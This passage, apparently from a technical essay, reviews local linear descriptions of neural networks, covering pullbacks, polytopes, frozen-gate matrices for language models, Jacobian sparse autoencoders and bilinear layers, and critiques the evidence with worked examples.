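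Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG11, and a transformer called PVT. The table compares the plain gradient with the softened pullback on three of their measures. Infidelity measures how badly the explanation predicts changes in the output when the image changes. Focus measures how much of the explanation falls on the right object when the input is a mosaic of several images. Sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the image changes slightly.

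| Network | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.3 → 6.0 | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.95 → 0.12 |
| VGG11 | 100.1 → 16.3 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.90 → 0.21 |
| PVT | 8.9 → 6.3 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 1.03 → 1.07 |

Satkiewicz and colleagues also substituted pullbacks for gradients in three more elaborate methods. Across three networks, four methods and five measures, the substitution improved 46 of 60 comparisons and worsened seven; the other seven were inconclusive. In the two convolutional networks, it improved 33 of 40. The results for the third network, PVT, are less relevant here because its gates are already smooth and the researchers didn't soften them further. In PVT, they tested the effect of holding factors such as the attention weights fixed during the backward pass.

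Soft gates vary smoothly with the input, which partly explains the lower sensitivity. The infidelity result is more informative because it means that a matrix that doesn't reproduce the output can predict the network's response to sizeable changes better than the exact local matrix does. This makes sense because the nearest region boundary is usually close, and there is no particular reason to expect the exact matrix to be more accurate once the image has left its region.

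Satkiewicz and colleagues also changed images by taking several steps along the softened pullback for a chosen class. With "ostrich" as the target, beaks and long necks appeared in photographs without ostriches, while the same procedure with gradients mostly produced noise. These pictures don't establish that the network uses those features to classify ordinary photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret cite earlier findings that the results of some saliency methods barely change when the model's weights are randomized, or partly reconstruct the input. None of the six measures in the pullback paper involves randomizing the weights. One compares the explanations for different classes, which were more alike with the stepwise method than with gradients (0.21 against 0.002 on ResNet-50). Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the classes share visual features.

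### Regions as units of meaning

In their 2022 essay on the polytope lens, Black, Sharkey and colleagues start from the regions instead of the matrix. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a trained network in terms of its internal parts, had mostly treated single units or directions (weighted combinations of units) as the basic parts. Single units are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things, such as cat ears and car wheels. Directions work better, but a network can represent more features than it has units, and the feature directions then overlap. ReLUs can suppress the resulting interference when it stays below a unit's threshold.

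The meaning of a direction can also depend on how large the activations are. Scaling up a hidden layer's activations keeps their direction the same but can switch later units on or off, so later layers may respond differently. In one example from Black and colleagues, scaling up the activations for a photograph of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah. They infer that a direction has a meaning only over some range, and they use polytopes to identify that range. Each polytope is a region of the hidden layer's activation space in which the same later units are active. They propose that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps.

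They expect neighbouring polytopes to have similar maps because only one unit differs between them, provided that no weights are unusually large. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a single unit can change the local matrix substantially, and the evidence that neighbouring regions behave alike in trained networks mostly concerns their outputs rather than the local matrices.

Black and colleagues grouped hidden activations from the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 with a clustering algorithm. Most clusters had one recognizable meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA strings or an emotional state. Clustering only the on/off patterns also gave meaningful groups. They note that this is not very surprising, because a full pattern confines the activations to a small region and so preserves much of the information about their size. Similar inputs also tend to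 lie close together in many representations, so meaningful clusters are weak evidence that polytopes are the right unit of analysis. For comparison, they extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2, and most of these also had a single meaning.

They also counted how many units changed state between the activations of two images and divided this count by the distance between them. This ratio was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and more robust in later layers. This fits the idea that walls help to separate classes.

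A further prediction held up less well. If walls mark where a direction changes its meaning, the predicted class should change where walls are dense. Black and colleagues did find a dense shell of walls when they scaled activations down towards zero. When they scaled activations up, the walls became sparser, yet the predicted class still changed. A long enough step within a single polytope can change the class without crossing a wall, because the logits are affine there and a different one can become the largest.

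They write that they're "not sure" whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The number of polytopes is enormous, and they had no way to break a polytope down into features that can be understood separately. If networks mostly represent features as directions, as the GPT-2 comparison suggests they do to some extent, the polytopes may add little. GPT-2 also uses a smooth activation function, so an on/off pattern there doesn't identify a region with a single affine map.

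Black and colleagues saw their clusters as a crude form of a larger project, the search for a set of directions that outnumber the units but are only active a few at a time. Their clusters were crude because a clustering allows only one to be active. Sparse autoencoders, which Armenta lists among the main tools of interpretability, have since pursued this search by learning directions, rather than regions, from hidden activations. Black and colleagues had argued that finding such a set would be a crucial step but not a full account, because each combination of active directions interferes differently, and the interference helps determine which later units switch on.

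## Can networks without ReLU, including language models, be written this way?

For a bias-free ReLU network, the local matrix reproduces the output at $x$ and also gives the exact response to small changes. With most other activation functions, no single matrix built from the units does both. Language models mostly use these other functions, so it matters whether someone has computed the matrix that reproduces the output or the one that gives the response to small changes.

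Take Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z\,g(z), \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The factor $g(z)$ acts as a soft gate that rises from 0 to 1. At $z = 1$ the output is 0.731, so the ratio of output to input is also 0.731, and multiplying $z$ by this ratio reproduces the output. The slope there is $g(z) + z\,g(z)(1 - g(z)) = 0.928$. At $z = -2$ the ratio is 0.119 and the slope is $-0.091$, so the ratio and the slope can differ in sign.

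These differences carry over to whole networks. If Swish replaces ReLU in the worked network, the output at $x = (2, 1, 1)$ is about $(0.92, 3.64)$. Multiplying the weight matrices with the ratios in place of the masks, and then with the slopes, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & -0.59 & 0.27 \\ 1.06 & 0.59 & 1.51 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.20 & 0.83 \\ 1.86 & 0.20 & 2.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

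The first is the frozen-gate matrix, which reproduces the output exactly when combined with the biases carried through the same ratios. The second is the Jacobian. Using the frozen-gate matrix to predict how the first output responds to the third input would give a value too low by a factor of three.

Armenta builds the knowledge matrix from output ratios, so its rows add up to the outputs for any activation function. The ratios have also been used in attribution, where the ε-LRP method amounts, in a limiting case, to a backward pass that uses them instead of slopes. Armenta also proves that networks computing the same function near $x$ share a matrix, but the theorem assumes that the ratios are locally constant, which is true for ReLU but not for Swish.

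One can also keep the slope and put the discrepancy into the offset. For Swish at $z = 1$, this gives $0.731 = 0.928 \times 1 - 0.197$. The resulting affine map has the right value and slope at $x$ but is only an approximation nearby.

### Which activation functions keep the two equal?

For an activation function $\phi$, the derivative of the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ is

$$\frac{z\,\phi'(z) - \phi(z)}{z^2},$$

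which is zero exactly when the slope equals the ratio. The two therefore agree at every nonzero $z$ only if the ratio is constant on each side of zero. So $\phi(z) = az$ for positive $z$ and $\phi(z) = bz$ for negative $z$. ReLU has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, leaky ReLU replaces the zero with a small positive number such as 0.01, and the absolute value has $b = -1$.

| Activation function | Ratio at $z = 2$ | Slope at $z = 2$ | Ratio at $z = -2$ | Slope at $z = -2$ |
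|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Absolute value | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hard-tanh | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| GELU | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Swish | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

Hard-tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, is piecewise linear like ReLU. But its outer pieces are nonzero constants, so its slope there differs from the ratio of its output to its input. At $z = 4$, for example, the slope is 0 and the ratio is 0.25. A hard-tanh network is still exactly affine on each activation region, with a local matrix that comes from the slopes and a local bias that includes the clipped values. Using the ratios instead would give a different matrix, which changes within a region.

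### Freezing a transformer at one prompt

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Most language models are transformers, which update these vectors layer by layer. The last token's final vector determines a score for every possible next token.

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extends the approach from bias-free denoisers to transformers. The method runs the model on one prompt and then treats three kinds of factor as constants:

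1. Normalization divides each vector by a measure of its own size. Holding that size at its value for the prompt turns the division into multiplication by a fixed number.
2. The activation functions multiply a linear term by a gate, such as $g(z)$ in Swish. Holding the gate fixed leaves the linear term.
3. Attention gives each position a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones. Those vectors are linear functions of the layer's normalized input, while the weights depend on it nonlinearly through a softmax. Holding the weights fixed leaves a linear map.

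What remains is additions and multiplications by fixed matrices. The linear layers in these models have no biases, so there is no offset, and the final vector is

$$y = \sum_i A_i x_i,$$

with one matrix $A_i$ for each token's embedding $x_i$. In Llama 3.2 3B the embeddings have 3,072 entries, so each $A_i$ is a 3,072×3,072 matrix. In software, one marks the frozen factors as constants and asks for the Jacobian in the usual way. The model's output doesn't change.

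Golden did this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and for several others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error of the reconstructed $y$ was below $10^{-13}$. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings gave a result far from the output.

The tiny reconstruction error confirms that the software implements the algebra correctly. It isn't evidence about how the model works, because the error would be just as small for a model with random weights.

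Computing the full set of matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on one GPU. For longer prompts, Golden used the Lanczos algorithm to compute only the leading singular vectors (16 for prompts of up to 100 tokens).

### What freezing leaves out

Normalization is the clearest case of the frozen matrix and the Jacobian coming apart. Divide the vector $(3, 4)$ by the root of its mean squared entry, 3.54, and the result is $(0.85, 1.13)$. The frozen matrix and the Jacobian of this step are

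$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & -0.14 \\ -0.14 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Doubling $(3, 4)$ doesn't change the normalized vector, so the Jacobian sends the direction $(3, 4)$ to zero. The frozen matrix instead sends $(3, 4)$ to the normalized vector. The frozen matrix has rank 2, while the Jacobian has rank 1.

Freezing part of a network can also hide an input's effect. The feedforward layers of Llama 3 pass one linear function of the input through Swish and multiply the result by another linear function of the input. A minimal version is $\mathrm{Swish}(x_1)\,x_2$, which equals 2.19 at $(1, 3)$. Freezing the whole Swish factor gives the row $(0, 0.73)$, which produces the right output because $0.73 \times 3 = 2.19$. The zero in this row would mean that the first input has no effect, but the true gradient is $(2.78, 0.73)$,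 so the first input has the larger effect.

We could instead freeze $g(x_1)\,x_2$ and keep the factor $x_1$. This gives the row $(2.19, 0)$, which attributes the whole output to $x_1$ instead of $x_2$. Both options hold nonlinear factors at their values for the prompt and reproduce the output equally well, so we can't choose between them from the output alone.

So the null space of a frozen-gate matrix isn't the set of input changes that leave the model's output unchanged, and the matrix's largest singular value isn't the model's sensitivity. Golden states that the matrix is accurate only at the prompt and would be "extremely different" a short distance away. The paper suggests that this matters less for language models, since their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points in between. I don't find this very reassuring, because replacing one token with another is a large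 step, and the frozen matrix doesn't predict the result of that either. It has to be recomputed for every prompt.

### Low rank and decoded words

Golden measured the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, of the matrices for 100 short phrases. It averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the embeddings to each layer's output fell with depth, apart from small exceptions inside one early layer.

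A stable rank near 1 means that one direction has a much larger gain than any other, but the others can still matter together. If one singular value is 10 and the other 3,071 are each 0.04, the stable rank is 1.05, but the participation ratio is about 168. Supporting the claim that these models operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces" would require a stricter measure than stable rank, and measurements of the Jacobian as well.

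The singular vectors can be turned into words. Left singular vectors are in the same space as the model's final vector, so the model's output layer can give them token scores. For right singular vectors, Golden found the tokens with the most similar embeddings. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading left singular vectors gave "most" and "first", and the right ones gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the prompt.

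This looks like a matrix that maps the content of the prompt to the prediction. But compare the trivial rank-one matrices that reproduce any output. With several tokens, they are

$$M_i = \frac{y\,x_i^{\mathsf T}}{\sum_j |x_j|^2}.$$

The left singular vector of $M_i$ points along $y$ and decodes to the most likely next tokens, and the right singular vector points along $x_i$ and decodes to the corresponding prompt token. So a matrix can have low rank and singular vectors that decode to predicted words and prompt words even if it contains no information about the computation.

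The second and third singular vectors are more interesting, since the trivial matrices don't have them. For Qwen 3 14B, which continues the same prompt with "only", the vectors for the last layers listed gave words such as "coast", "span", "deck" and "ship", and places such as Kuwait, Edmonton and Tulsa. Golden describes the places as locations with notable bridges. That may be right, but it's easy to find an explanation for a short list of words after seeing it. Vectors from early layers didn't decode to anything intelligible.

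Golden also compared the decoded words of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. In 38 of the 100 phrases, Qwen's secondary vectors contained related words in other languages, mostly Chinese, while Llama's rarely did. This difference is plausible given how the models were trained. Golden also describes Llama as exploring more abstract concepts, but only 14 phrases fit that description.

### Were there any interventions?

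Because many matrices reproduce one output, the evidence for this particular one has to come from changing something and checking the result. Golden reports one such experiment, with three pilot examples. It takes the frozen-gate matrix $A^{\text{steer}}$ from the embeddings to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blends the result with that layer's normal activation $h$:

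$$h' = \lambda h + (1 - \lambda)\,A^{\text{steer}} x_{\text{new}}.$$

The rest of the model then runs as usual. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about visiting Arizona with a made-up Grand Canyon trail named after the bridge, and Gemma 3 12B continued one about New York with a made-up Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

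Golden takes this as validation that the matrix captures meaning. The experiment does show that the product contains usable information about the bridge. However, if one singular value dominates, $A^{\text{steer}} x_{\text{new}}$ is close to a multiple of $u_1$ whatever the new prompt is. The experiment then amounts to adding a fixed vector to the layer, a standard technique that doesn't need the matrix. The paper doesn't compare the matrix with any other operator. The obvious control is the trivial matrix built from the same layer's output for "The Golden Gate", which I expect would work about as well.

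Some independent evidence suggests that freezing can be useful. In tests by Satkiewicz and colleagues, it did better than ordinary gradients in 13 of 20 comparisons for the vision transformer. The result is modest and concerns a different kind of model, but it includes a baseline.

### Jacobians between learned features

Other researchers compute true Jacobians of language-model layers and test how far they hold. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, study the MLP, the feedforward part of a transformer layer. They train one sparse autoencoder on its inputs and another on its outputs. Each describes a vector with a few active features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. They want each output feature to depend on only a few input features, so they add to the training loss the penalty

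$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from input features to output features, $k$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

With about 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian for a single token has around a billion entries. Only $k = 32$ features are active on each side, so Farnik and colleagues restricted the function to those and needed only $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries. They also derived a formula that takes three matrix multiplications instead of 32 backward passes. Training a pair of these autoencoders on a small model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary one.

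The penalty made the Jacobians much sparser, with little loss in the autoencoders' reconstruction of the activations. Trained models also had sparser Jacobians than the same models with random weights, and gained more from the penalty. This comparison links the sparsity to something the model learned, which reconstruction accuracy can't do.

A Jacobian describes only small changes, so they also tested large ones. In a middle layer of Pythia-410m, they lowered an active input feature by 1 (the median value was 2.5) and recorded the change in each active output feature. The Jacobian predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. Smooth activation functions evidently don't prevent a matrix from being accurate over a useful range. The percentage makes the predictions look a little better than they are, though, because the penalty pushes most entries of the Jacobian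 towards zero, so many of the successes are presumably pairs where the output barely changes.

Because the Jacobian includes only active features, it also can't show what would happen if an inactive feature switched on. The method handles one MLP at a time and leaves out attention. Farnik and colleagues' implementation doesn't cover the gated layers that most recent models use, although they expect these to be easy to add. They found the strongest feature pairs generally interpretable but consider how to interpret such pairs properly an unsolved problem.

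In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand use the SVD of a true Jacobian to steer a model. They steer with the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian from one layer's activations to a later layer's. Power iteration finds these vectors in roughly 15 forward passes. They tested the method on Qwen3-14B.

### Averaging over a thousand prompts

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use Jacobians to find out which words a model is disposed to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

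$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average runs over positions $t$, positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives one row, and so one direction in the layer's activation space, for every token in the vocabulary. Combinations of a few of these directions, typically at most 25, with positive weights make up what they call the J-space.

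The averaging is deliberate. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the use of the concept in that prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues want only the first. The price is that $J_\ell$ need not describe any particular input. For example, the worked ReLU network has two regions whose local matrices are $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$. Their average is

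$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1.5 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It has rank 2 although both matrices have rank 1, and its first output ignores the first input, which is true in neither region.

Experiments therefore have to show whether the average is useful, and the interventions test this much more thoroughly. In one experiment, researchers ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category and name it. When they replace the component along the "Soccer" direction with one along "Rugby", the model answers "Rugby". Across many such swaps, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

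Gurnee and colleagues also took separately obtained concept vectors and split each into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When both were rescaled to the same size, the J-space part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. They acknowledge that a link between these directions and the model's words is partly built in, because they chose the directions by their effect on output tokens. Still, the Golden Gate experiment lacks a control like the comparison with the remainder. Their qualitative results did not change when they froze the attention patterns while computing the Jacobians.

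The directions exist only for concepts that fit in a single token, and the readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

### Layers with a simpler matrix

Some of these difficulties disappear if the layer itself is simpler. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions entry by entry, with no Swish or ReLU:

$$q(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

Pearce and colleagues (2025) study such layers for interpretability. Holding the first factor fixed gives the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(Wx)\,V$, which is linear in $x$, so doubling the input doubles the matrix. The Jacobian is

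$$J(x) = \operatorname{diag}(Wx)\,V + \operatorname{diag}(Vx)\,W,$$

and multiplying it by $x$ gives $2q(x)$. So half the Jacobian reproduces the output. Unlike an arbitrary frozen-gate matrix, it has the same row space and null space as the Jacobian, and its singular values are exactly half as large.

With two inputs and the single output $x_1 x_2$, freezing one factor at $(1, 3)$ gives $(0, 1)$ or $(3, 0)$, depending on the choice. Half the Jacobian is $(1.5, 0.5)$, which doesn't depend on any such choice. The response to a step of any size also has an exact formula,

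$$q(x + \delta) = q(x) + J(x)\,\delta + q(\delta).$$

For $\delta = (1, 1)$ in the example, this is $3 + 4 + 1 = 8$, and indeed $2 \times 4 = 8$.

A ReLU layer can have a different matrix in each of a huge number of regions, but a bilinear layer needs only one fixed symmetric matrix per output. If $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the $k$-th rows of $W$ and $V$, written as columns, then

$$q_k(x) = x^{\mathsf T} Q_k x, \qquad Q_k = \tfrac12\bigl(w_k v_k^{\mathsf T} + v_k w_k^{\mathsf T}\bigr),$$

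and row $k$ of half the Jacobian is $x^{\mathsf T} Q_k$. The eigenvectors of $Q_k$ describe the output for all inputs at once. In the example,

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

so the output grows with the size of the sum and shrinks with the size of the difference.

This applies to only one layer, because two bilinear layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree four, and their combined matrix is no longer linear in the input. Normalization and attention bring back the problems described above. A model trained with Swish gates would also need retraining, or at least fine-tuning, before anyone could analyze it this way.
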